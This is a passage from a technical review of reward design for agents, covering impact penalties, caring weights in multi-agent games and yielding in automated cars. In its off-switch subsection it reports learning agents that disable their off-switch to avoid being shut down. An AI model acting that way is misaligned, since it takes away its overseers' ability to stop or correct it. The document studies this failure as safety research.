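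1 − λ

Doing nothing has no penalty and scores 0. When the weight exceeds 1, finishing scores below 0, so the agent does better by never finishing. That threshold is the freezing ratio of reward to impact, both of which equal 1 here.

The limit is the same in different environments because the layout of the board, the number of auxiliary goals and their random rewards all cancel out. It does depend on the task reward, so if the target were worth 10, the agent would finish at weights up to about 10. It also depends on the scale, because Turner and colleagues allow designers to divide the penalty by that of some mild action instead. If finishing had 50 times the impact of that action, the limit would be 1/50.

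The agent can also freeze at a penalty weight slightly below 1, because its other moves have penalties too. If these add up to p after scaling, finishing scores about 1 − λ × (1 + p), so the agent freezes when the weight λ reaches 1/(1 + p). In the example, pushing the crate to the right adds 0.03, so the limit is about 0.97. A low discount factor makes p larger, because the agent's abilities then depend mainly on nearby squares and change with every step. Turner and colleagues observed this effect and used a discount factor of 0.996.

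At that discount factor, a detour of two steps reduces the reward for finishing by only 0.8 per cent, while pushing the crate into the corner adds 0.14 to the scaled penalty. The agent prefers the detour once the weight exceeds about 0.05, so the useful weights run from about 0.05 to 0.97. A designer who lowers the weight until the agent acts can start near the top of that range.

### Five boards, two of them with a person

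The experiments used a default penalty weight of 0.67 and 30 auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues averaged performance over 50 trials, each with new random goals, and varied the weight, the discount factor and the number of goals. The agent in the table learned from experience, without a model of the board.

| Board | Unwanted effect | No penalty | Weight of 0.67 | Weight above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
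| Options | Crate stuck in a corner | Pushes it into the corner | Avoids this and finishes | Never finishes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Bumps into the person | Avoids this and finishes | Never finishes |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Leaves the pallet alone and finishes | Leaves the pallet alone and finishes | Never finishes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Disables it | Disables it | Leaves it alone |
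| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on a belt | Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | No target square, so the limit of 1 does not apply |

On the Damage board, the person disappears when the agent bumps into them. This reduces what the agent can bring about later, so the agent has a reason to go round them. But the formula has no term for injury. It protects the person for the same reason it protects the crate, and it would not protect someone whose removal made no difference to any of the auxiliary goals.

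With no penalty, the agent on this board bumps into the person, so this unwanted effect must return at some point as the weight falls from 0.67 to 0. Turner and colleagues report that the unwanted effect on the Options board also returns at small weights, because the penalty is then too weak to deter the agent from taking the short cut.

The Interference board tests whether the penalty itself causes harm. An agent without a penalty has no reason to touch the pallet, so the penalty cannot improve its behaviour. The experimenters score each run separately from the agent's own reward, adding 1 for finishing the task and deducting 2 for the unwanted effect. An agent scores 1 if it finishes and leaves the pallet alone, and 0 if it stands still. On the Damage board, a careless agent finishes but causes the unwanted effect, so it scores −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by standing still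 out of the way.

When Turner and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent went out of its way to stop the pallet, much as agents with the same penalty and baseline took the sushi. At one setting in an early draft of *Conservative Agency*, the agent also kept a person from eating sushi. In *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post about that draft, Turner suspected a fault in how the agent learned, because agents that planned with the same learned values behaved well. Further experiments confirmed his suspicion.

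### An off-switch that the agent disables

On the Correction board, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and it needs more than two steps to reach the target. The best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail its task. At a penalty weight of 0.67, the learning agent disables the switch.

This happens because the formula only compares acting now with waiting one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is still running. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, or about 0.004 after scaling, which is far too small to matter.

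This agent leaves the switch alone and accepts being shut down only when the weight is above 1. At those weights it also no longer gains anything by reaching the target, so it would not finish a task anyway.

A version that plans with a model of the board behaves better. At a weight of 0.67, it lets itself be shut down, and it also achieves the best outcome on the other four boards. It compares disabling the switch and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time. If it waits the whole time, it is switched off and can achieve nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 250, or about 1 after scaling.

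The planning agent passes only if the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch, because staying on increases what it can do.

### Standing still does not help anyone

An agent that freezes gives up its whole task return, as a self-sacrificing agent might, but others gain nothing except being left alone. In Craft World, the agent with a high caring weight fetched wood for the next user because its bonus kept rising with that user's return. An impact penalty, by contrast, cannot fall below 0, and the no-op already has a penalty of 0. As the penalty weight rises, the agent gives up every plan that has any impact, and in the limit it does nothing.

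Helping someone also has an impact. The delivery robot can drive through a workspace, take a detour or bring supplies. As the penalty weight rises, it would switch from driving through the workspace to taking the detour, and then stop moving. It would not bring the supplies at any weight, provided that carrying them changes the world more than the detour does. The formula also counts gains in ability, so the robot would incur a penalty even for a favour that gave it new options, such as clearing a blocked corridor.

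Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. On that reading, a designer with serious doubts about the reward should want the agent to freeze, as long as an idle agent is safe.

### When doing nothing causes harm

An agent driving a car cannot safely do nothing, as Turner notes in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, his blog post explaining the experiments. If doing nothing would lead to a crash, comparing the agent's actions with a no-op penalises it at every step for not crashing.

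The scaling can make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a car is approaching a bend. If the agent steers, its attainable utilities add up to 100, and if it does nothing, the car will probably crash and they add up to 10. The penalty for steering is 90 and the scale is 10, so the scaled penalty is 9. With one such bend on the way to a destination worth 1, the trip scores

1 − λ × (1 + 9)

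At any weight above 0.1, the agent does better by letting go of the wheel. It receives no penalty for the crash, because the formula treats crashing as doing nothing. The default weight of 0.67 would be far too high here, although it works on all the boards with a person.

Turner answers that the designer has chosen the wrong default behaviour, and that comparing each action with inaction at that moment is still sound. For a car, the default might be to slow down and pull over. A high weight would then make the agent pull over instead of letting go of the wheel. But the designer has to know which default is safe, and for an unfamiliar task this may require some of the knowledge about harm that the penalty was supposed to replace.

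### The same penalty in SafeLife

The five boards have at most a few dozen states each, while *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used boards with billions. These boards came from *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment by Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The Weights & Biases sweep, which had a simpler penalty, also used SafeLife.

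The agent earns rewards for creating grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns. The experimenters measure how much it disturbs them by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where those cells would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to this side-effect score. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die.

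Learning to pursue a goal that assigns a separate random reward to each of billions of states would take far too long. Turner and colleagues therefore used a single auxiliary goal, which they produced in three stages:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learns to compress what the agent sees into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and a second network spends a million steps learning how well the agent can pursue it.
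3. The agent learns its task over 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal.

The weight rises gradually during the third stage, from 0.001 to 0.1 by default, so the agent can learn the task first and reduce the damage later. Turner and colleagues explain that if the weight is too large, the agent has no time to adapt what it has learned and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. An agent in training can therefore end up doing nothing at a weight where a better policy would still finish the task.

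They tested four tasks and compared the agent with one that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

On two of the tasks, the agent without a penalty earned less than the agent with one, so it had not found its best policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a hint that speeds up learning.

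They also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random, this penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation on two and about as much on the third, but the agent earned less reward on all three. When new cells did appear at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered about the board.

### What happened as the weight rose

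On the first of the four tasks, Turner and colleagues also trained agents with higher final penalty weights. They averaged the results over the last 100 episodes of each run, with five runs on each of three sets of eight boards. The last column of the table shows the side-effect score divided by the reward.

| Final weight | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
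| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | – |

The first increase in the penalty weight halved the damage and reduced the reward by less than 2 per cent. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the damage score by another 1.2 but reduced the reward by 18.8. Damage per unit of reward then rose slightly, which suggests that the agents with weights above 0.1 were doing less of the task rather than doing it more carefully. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving.

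Reward declines over several weights in SafeLife, while the gridworld agent freezes at a single weight. This may be partly because the SafeLife results are averaged across boards, and agents on different boards can freeze at different weights. The SafeLife formula also omits the scale and divides only by the number of auxiliary goals, so the impact of finishing is not fixed at 1 and the freezing point depends on the size of the auxiliary values. A weight of 1 in this table is therefore not equivalent to a weight of 1 on the five gridworld boards.

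The number of auxiliary goals also mattered. At a penalty weight of 0.1, agents with two goals did about as well as agents with one. Agents with four earned only 9.6 and had a side-effect score of 3.77, nearly as high as with no penalty. Agents with eight almost stopped doing the task, earning 0.2, but still had a side-effect score of 1.27. In the gridworlds, extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. The difference surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no explanation for it.

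### How well the results hold up

The freezing limit of 1 follows from the formula, but the SafeLife results are less certain. Turner and colleagues ran the experiments only once, chose their settings on the first task, and tested the agents on their training boards. Results varied with the set of boards. On the first task, the default penalty left 28 per cent of the side effects in the main comparison and 52 per cent in the sweep.

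The benefit also shrank when the agents saw more boards. With a new board in every episode, the default agent's side-effect score was 3.93, compared with 5.04 for an agent without a penalty. That is a reduction of 22 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when there were fewer boards. The default agent also earned less reward, 26.1 compared with 32.1 without a penalty. With an auxiliary goal based on 16 numbers instead of one, the agent earned 32.0 and reduced side effects by about as much as the default agent did.

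The random auxiliary goals may also have contributed less to the gridworld results than the other design choices. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it compared each action with a no-op and penalised gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues' results with a stepwise baseline on the sushi and vase boards support part of this prediction.

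*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, includes both sets of experiments. It describes the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but does not claim to offer a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power. It also recasts the problem as a game in which a person reveals the true objective only after the agent has started to act. Until then, the agent does best by keeping its expected performance high across a range of plausible objectives.

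In a note added to the blog post in 2021, Turner still expected the method to solve much of the side-effect problem for agents less capable than humans, when one agent works for one person. He expected problems when an agent does not act on objects near it. The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities, so it counts the loss when a robot breaks a nearby tool. An agent that harms someone on the other side of the world may lose no abilities, and the penalty is then 0 however high its weight.

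## Cleanup and Harvest: caring weights when every agent is learning

In most of the experiments so far, only one agent had a caring weight, and the others followed a fixed policy or moved at random. When every agent has a weight and learns, each one's behaviour changes the problem the others face. A higher weight can then leave all of them better off, including those that gave something up, or all of them worse off.

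### Two players who can help each other

In the donation game, two players each decide once whether to help the other. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player ends with 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 3.

A selfish player does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end with 0 each. A player with a caring weight gains 3 times that weight from helping and loses 1, so helping becomes the best choice at a weight of 1/3. For any numbers, the switch point is

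cost to the helper / benefit to the other player

Once both weights are above 1/3, both players help and each ends with 2, so each player's own return has risen with the weight. In a fixed world, a single agent's task return never improves as its weight goes up. The proof of that rule assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same, but here the other player's behaviour changes too. If only one player's weight rises above 1/3, the rule holds, and that player's return falls from 0 to −1.

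Now suppose helping costs 3 and gives the other player only 1. The switch point is 3. Above it, both players help and each ends with −2. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn named this situation the altruist's dilemma.

| Cost | Benefit | Switch point | Both weights below it | Both weights above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 each | 2 each |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 each | −2 each |

The players do badly even by their own altruistic standard. With a weight of 4, each scores −2 + 4 × (−2) = −10 when both help, and each would score 0 if neither helped. But neither player can raise its score by stopping alone, because it would gain 3 and the other would lose 1, changing its score by 3 − 4 × 1 = −1.

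When one agent sacrifices itself in a fixed world, others gain something. But in the altruist's dilemma everyone loses 3 by helping and gains only 1 from being helped, so others' welfare falls as the weight rises. A weight of 1 avoids both dilemmas, because a player with that weight helps exactly when the benefit is larger than the helper's loss.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists use the same condition to explain why animals help their relatives. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

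relatedness × benefit ≥ cost

Relatedness takes the place of the caring weight, and gains and losses are counted in offspring. In the paper's example, a lioness can feed her sister's starving cub with food that would have gone to her own healthy one. Her sister gains 1 offspring and she loses the equivalent of 1/4 of an offspring, so the switch point is a relatedness of 1/4. The example sets relatedness at 0.5, which is above the switch point, so feeding her sister's cub is the better choice.

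Genetic relatedness is never more than 1. An animal that follows the rule therefore never gives up more than its relative receives, and two such animals cannot fall into the altruist's dilemma.

Butler and Egerstedt apply the rule to robots, which have no genes to share. They replace relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. This ratio can be any positive number. In a simulation, two robots had to swap places, but a constraint that kept them apart made them block each other. They got past the deadlock when they weighed each other's progress equally. When one robot's task was less important, that robot backed away from its own goal to let the other through and took the longer detour.

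A ratio of this kind also rules out the altruist's dilemma in the symmetric game. If one robot gives the other a weight of 4, the other gives it a weight of 1/4, so the two weights cannot both be above 1. In the game where helping takes 3 units from the helper and gives the other robot 1, only the less important robot helps. The sacrifice is worthwhile under the importance the designer assigned, because the unit the other robot gains counts four times as much as each unit the helper loses.

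### A river to clean and apples to leave

Most studies of learning groups use longer games, in which agents discover for themselves how to help. Two of the most common are Cleanup and Harvest (also called Clean Up and Commons Harvest). Both are gridworlds in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard on one side of the board, and a river on the other side slowly fills with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and stop growing above a certain level. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river and earns nothing for the work, so each agent has an incentive to eat apples while others clean.

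In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back faster when there are more of them. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. Harvest therefore calls for restraint rather than the work that Cleanup requires. In the versions that Wei and colleagues used, agents in both games could also fire a penalty beam, which reduced the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

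In Cleanup and Harvest, unlike in the donation game, a player's switch point can depend on what the other players do. Cleaning a little of a filthy river may bring no apples unless someone else cleans as well, and leaving the last apple achieves nothing if a neighbour then eats it.

### From a weight of 1/9 to a weight of 9

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup with selfishness shares from 0.9 to 0.1, which correspond to caring weights from 1/9 to 9. They ran ten trials with different random seeds for each setting. Their agents care about fairness as well as the total:

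utility = (α × R₁^ρ + (1 − α) × R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R₁ is the agent's own return from that step on, R₂ is the other agent's, and α is the selfishness share. When the fairness coefficient ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values give extra weight to whoever earns less, so the effective caring weight depends on the two returns. With α at 0.3 and ρ at 0.6, an agent gives the other a weight of 7/3 when their returns are equal, about 3.1 when its own return is twice the other's, and about 1.8 when its own return is half the other's.

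The sweep held ρ at 0.6. As the selfishness share fell, the agents cleaned more and divided the cleaning more evenly. At the lowest selfishness shares, however, they divided both the cleaning and the apples very unequally.

The formula suggests why a very altruistic pair might end up like this. Suppose one agent stays at the river to clean it and never eats. It scores well because the other's apples count for much more than its own. The other agent cares just as much, but cleaning the river does nothing for a partner who eats no apples, so it may as well eat them itself. Neither can raise its score by changing its behaviour alone.

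With the selfishness share fixed at 0.3, lowering the fairness coefficient ρ from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed how much the agents cleaned, but it made them share the work and the apples more evenly.

Wei and colleagues ran a separate test in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They compared three other kinds of agents with their own, which had a selfishness share of 0.3 and a fairness coefficient of 0.2. In the last column, 0 means that one agent did all the cleaning and 1 means that both did the same amount.

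| What each agent maximises | Reward per step, both agents | Cleaning | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| The average reward | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Its own reward, less a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| The formula with altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The agents in the second row earned 42 per cent less than those in the last row, although they cleaned almost as much. They maximise the average reward, which corresponds to a caring weight of 1, so they would have had the highest reward in the table if they had optimised perfectly. In all ten of their trials, one agent cleaned and the other ate. With the altruism and fairness formula, both agents cleaned regularly in nine trials out of ten.

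Giving everyone the same goal makes the best joint plan stable, because no agent gains by leaving it. It can also make a worse plan stable if improving on it would require two agents to change at once. Fairness may have helped here by making the lopsided arrangement less attractive. Wei and colleagues also chose both of their coefficients through a search, which gave their agents an advantage over those with a fixed weight of 0 or 1.

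In Harvest, selfish pairs improved quickly early in training, then got worse as they learned to strip the board of apples. Lowering the selfishness share reduced this decline and eventually eliminated it. Fairness had much less effect. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even a value of −10 did not fully prevent the decline. Selfish pairs already had an equality score of 0.99, since both agents depleted the apples and ended up with few. Their reward was 0.49 per step, compared with 0.72 for pairs using the altruism and fairness formula.

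### How much self-interest a group can keep

The lowest caring weight that gets a whole group to cooperate is a property of the game, and researchers can try to measure it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let agents agree to exchange part of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

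reward after exchange = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep and still all prefer to cooperate. A high level means that a little concern for others is enough. In terms of a caring weight on each of the other agents, s corresponds to

(1 − s) / ((n − 1) × s)

In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the switch point of 1/3 gives a self-interest level of 0.75. When s is 1/n, each agent counts everyone's reward equally and the weight is 1. The self-interest level cannot be lower than 1/n, because Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperation raises the total reward. Their scale therefore stops at a weight of 1 and excludes the weights that produce the altruist's dilemma.

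A group can also start to cooperate in stages. In an example from Willis and colleagues, each player can contribute up to 1 dollar to a public fund. The fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest, then divides the money equally among the players. Suppose there are five players, and the fund multiplies the first 50 cents of each contribution by 4 and the rest by 2.

| Share kept | Caring weight on each other player | Contribution | Each player ends with |
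|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Below 1/16 | Nothing | $1.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1/16 to 3/8 | 50 cents | $2.50 |
| Below 0.4 | Above 3/8 | $1 | $3.00 |

In longer games, the level can't be calculated from a formula, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents. They first train selfish agents, starting with one on the board and adding more. They then lower the share of their reward that the agents keep, step by step, and look for the point where the group earns about as much as it ever does. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because cooperation has to replace habits the agents have already learned.

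In the first stage, groups of two to four selfish agents in Commons Harvest kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven ate them until none grew back. An agent gets the whole value of the apple it eats but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose the group loses 4.5 future apples for each one eaten, and the loss is spread evenly. In a group of four, an agent's share of the loss is more than one apple, so it leaves the apple uneaten. In a group of seven, its share is only about 0.64, so it eats the apple unless it gives the others a weight of at least 0.09. A weight that works in a small group may therefore be too low in a larger one.

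In one of the two games with seven agents, the group's reward rose sharply as the agents kept less.

| Share kept | Caring weight on each other agent | Mean group reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1/5 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 | 30 |

The results in the first two rows are significantly worse than the best result, which puts the self-interest level at about 0.29. This means an agent in this group has to value each other agent's apple at two fifths of its own. Giving others more weight than that did not improve the group's results. With less weight, results varied widely between runs, which suggests that some groups had learned to cooperate and others had not.

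The true switch point may be at a lower weight. The agents continued training from one share to the next, so those with a weight of 2/5 had practised for longer than those with a weight of 1/3. Part of the jump from 295 to 540 could be due to the extra training.

Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents, shows how the rewards alone can suggest where a switch will fall. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, shared among all five, and a blue one gives 3, shared among the other four. If all three are equally easy to reach and regrowth plays no part, an agent with a caring weight of c values them at

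red = 1

green = 0.4 + 1.6c

blue = 3c

Red is best below a weight of 1/3, which corresponds to keeping a share of 0.43, and blue is best above it. At exactly 1/3, red and blue are both worth 1 and green is worth 0.93, so no weight makes green the best choice. As the weight rises, the agent switches directly from red, the selfish mushroom, to blue, which gives it nothing, and skips green, which benefits everybody.

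### A high total and an agent with nothing

Total reward, the usual measure of success in these games, does not depend on how it is divided among the agents. Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents judge others' welfare by their own rewards, therefore also report Nash welfare, which falls when any agent ends with little. To calculate it, they add 1 to each agent's return, take the geometric mean (the nth root of the product for n agents), and subtract 1.

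Two agents with 100 apples each have a Nash welfare of 100. If one has 200 and the other has none, the total is the same but the Nash welfare is about 13.

In Clean Up with three agents, a group whose agents saw one another's true rewards ended with average returns of 585, 425 and 0, for a total of 1,010 and a Nash welfare of 62. A group whose agents had to guess one another's rewards ended with 335, 260 and 173. Its total was lower, at 768, but its Nash welfare was higher, at 246.

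The contrast was similar with five agents. The figures are averages over eight runs.

| What agents care about | How they judge others' welfare | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | – | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Others' average | True rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Others' average | Own guess, added to the reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Others' average | Own guess, used to adjust the policy directly | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
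| Inequality | True rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequality | Own guess, including future apples | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The group with the highest total split into eaters and cleaners. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. In the last row, each agent took about a fifth of the apples, and the total was only 12 per cent lower.

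Agents that guessed the rewards and added the guess to their own reward split in the same way, so seeing the true rewards did not cause the split. How an agent uses the guess seems to matter more. But Mohamed and colleagues tuned each kind of learner separately, so the rows also differ in their weights and other settings.

A caring weight can make even the agent with nothing prefer the unequal outcome. Suppose every agent in the two groups of three has a plain weight on the others' average return. For the poorest agent, the unequal outcome is worth 505 times the weight, and the more equal one is worth its own return of 173 plus 297.5 times the weight. It therefore prefers the unequal outcome once the weight exceeds about 0.83. The two richer agents also prefer that outcome at that weight, so measuring how well agents achieve their own objectives would not reveal a problem.

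Concern about inequality can fail in the opposite way. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be ahead of one that is cleaning, although more apples will soon grow for the cleaner. In the tuning runs, agents that saw true rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether, and the group harvested nothing. The whole group froze because an agent that eats nothing can never be ahead. The tuning therefore selected a weak penalty for the fifth row of the table. Counting the apples an agent could expect in the future removed much of the apparent gap and let a working group form.

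Nash welfare can also be misleading. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, those that cared about others' average reward and saw true rewards collected 657 apples, but one agent took about 560 of them and the Nash welfare was only 6. Selfish agents collected only 211 apples but scored 30, because their harvests were about equally small. Agents whose formula rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else's scored highest, at 42. Mohamed and colleagues therefore consider Nash welfare together with the total and the lowest return.

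In some games, fairness is possible only over many rounds. In the five-agent Escape Room game, trained groups reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time so that the other two could leave. When Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead, groups began to share the lever-pulling. In one version, the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree whose turn it was, so the wrong number of them often pulled the lever.

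### Cooperation that learners do not find

Agents can also fail to learn cooperation that their objective rewards. In Malenfant and Richards's key-sharing gridworld, passing on the key is the best policy even at a caring weight of 0, but most of the learning algorithms did not find it.

Suppose an agent has opened its door and believes that the other will find the key and use it with probability q. If it drops the key, it can expect to gain

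q × (1 + 1.5 × caring weight)

The 1 is the agent's own reward for both doors being open, and the 1.5 is what the other agent receives for its door and for the joint success. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 makes the gain 2.5 times as large. But early in training the other agent rarely knows what to do with a key, so q is close to 0 and the gain is tiny even at a weight of 1. The agent may stop dropping the key before the other agent has learned to use it, which leaves the other agent with no practice.

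The results fit this explanation. Several of the algorithms combine the agents' value estimates into one for the whole team, which resembles a caring weight of 1. Agents trained with these methods dropped the key less often than agents that moved at random, and some stopped opening their own doors reliably. Malenfant and Richards suspect that noise from teammates who earned nothing makes an agent's own success hard to detect in a shared estimate.

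Seeing their own latest action helped only the agents trained with a plain policy gradient method, which could then connect the joint reward with having dropped the key earlier. With longer training they succeeded fairly often, but their success rate still varied widely.

Malenfant and Richards then changed the learning rule without changing the rewards. The joint reward depends on the other agent's policy, which shifts as that agent learns, so they added a correction for this shift to each update. A version that used only the agent's own policy produced the most stable success. It requires the designer to know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which part is joint.

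If a group stays selfish at some caring weight, that weight is therefore not necessarily below the switch point. In this game every weight favours sharing, and raising the weight further would not have given the agents information about what their partners needed to learn.

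## Cars that yield: concern for other road users from none to total

Drivers and pedestrians adapt to an automated car, much as the learners in Cleanup adapt to one another. Researchers usually express an automated car's caring weight as a social value orientation angle, from 0 degrees (only self) to 90 degrees (only others). Most of the experiments below cover part of this range, and all use simulated traffic.

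### The seconds lost by stopping

Suppose a car approaches someone waiting to cross, and stopping and speeding up again takes the car 8 seconds. This made-up example shows why the same car might stop in one street and not in another.

| Situation | Car loses | Others gain | Switch point | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road behind the car | 8 s | 3 s | 2.7 | 69° |
| Long line of cars, only the pedestrian counts | 8 s | 20 s | 0.4 | 22° |
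| Long line of cars, two drivers behind also count | 8 s | 4 s | 2 | 63° |

On an empty road the pedestrian would wait only 3 seconds for the car to pass, so stopping would delay the car a lot and save the pedestrian little. In a long line of cars the pedestrian might wait 20 seconds, and the car should stop at a much lower weight on others. But if two drivers behind it also lose 8 seconds each, the others' total gain is only 20 − 16 = 4 seconds. The weight at which the car starts to yield therefore depends heavily on whom the designer counts among the others.

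### One car and one pedestrian

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Luca Crosato and colleagues trained cars to drive along a 60-metre street while one pedestrian tried to cross. They wrote their own two-dimensional simulator and used this reward:

reward = cos φ × car's part + sin φ × pedestrian's part

Here φ is the angle. The car's part includes −100 for a collision, 40 for reaching the end of the street, and a speed term of −4 that encourages the car to finish quickly. The pedestrian's part grows with the pedestrian's walking speed, but only while the pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The pedestrian's part shrinks towards zero when the car is very close, which encourages the car to stop further back.

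The experimenters tested five angles, up to 80 degrees. The last row of the table shows what their formula gives at 90 degrees.

| Angle | Caring weight | Reward for a collision | Reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −100 | 40 |
| 20° | 0.36 | −94 | 38 |
| 40° | 0.84 | −77 | 31 |
| 60° | 1.7 | −50 | 20 |
| 80° | 5.7 | −17 | 7 |
| 90° | no finite value | 0 | 0 |

At each angle, Crosato and colleagues trained one car with each of two learning algorithms. They tested every car in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian who watches the traffic and 1,000 with one who walks out regardless. All ten cars reached the end of the street every time without hitting anyone.

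In encounters with the same starting conditions, the car at 0 degrees sped up to keep the pedestrian from crossing, the car at 40 degrees yielded, and the car at 80 degrees slowed down early to invite the pedestrian to cross. Yielding therefore began between a weight of 0 and 0.84 in these encounters. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian also grew with the angle. The success rate was 100 per cent at every angle, so it can't be used to choose the best one.

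Even the selfish car stopped for a pedestrian who ignored the traffic, because a collision would have lowered its own reward by 100. It pushed ahead only when the pedestrian was likely to give way.

The formula does not measure how much time the pedestrian saves. A pedestrian who crosses behind the car adds nothing to the car's reward, however short the wait. For a pedestrian who crosses in front, the formula adds up walking speed over the crossing, which gives the distance walked. Apart from discounting and the adjustment for closeness, the car therefore gets about the same reward for letting someone cross who would have waited 20 seconds as for someone who would have waited 3, so it has no reason to distinguish between the first two rows of the earlier table.

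At 90 degrees, this formula would also give the car no reward for reaching the end of the street once the pedestrian is across. Standing still would then score as well as driving on, and the car's choice would depend on chance details of its training.

When Crosato and colleagues trained the cars only with the cautious pedestrian, the cars became aggressive even at angles near 90 degrees. The pedestrian seldom stepped out, so the cars rarely received the bonus for braking. The researchers solved this by using a reckless pedestrian for the first half of the training, which forced the cars to try braking.

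### Joining a motorway at 0, 45 and 90 degrees

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, tested both ends of the range, though only one angle in between. The car has to join a motorway from a slip road with a merging lane 200 metres long. The experiment used SUMO, a standard traffic simulator, in which a quarter of the drivers in the lane next to the slip road were uncooperative during the tests. The reward in the merging area is

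reward = cos φ × own utility + sin φ × others' utility

The car's own utility rises with its speed and falls if it is faster than the car in front. The other road users are the drivers directly ahead of and behind the gap it joins. Their utility rises with the size of the gap and falls if the car joins away from the middle or more slowly than the driver behind. A crash gives −20 at every angle.

Each column below covers 100 merges in medium traffic. A conflict means at least one vehicle braked hard. The two rows on closing speed count merges in which the vehicles would have collided within 10 seconds if neither had changed speed.

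| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring weight | 0 | 1 | no finite value |
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Closing on the car in front | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Car behind closing on it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Far from the middle of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The selfish car cut in front of faster traffic. The fully altruistic car avoided this, but often joined too fast behind the car in front and had to brake. It braked hard in four of its seven conflicts. The car at 45 degrees had the fewest conflicts and was the best of the three overall. It also avoided collisions in lighter and heavier traffic, with conflicts in 2 per cent of merges in lighter traffic and 5 per cent in heavier traffic.

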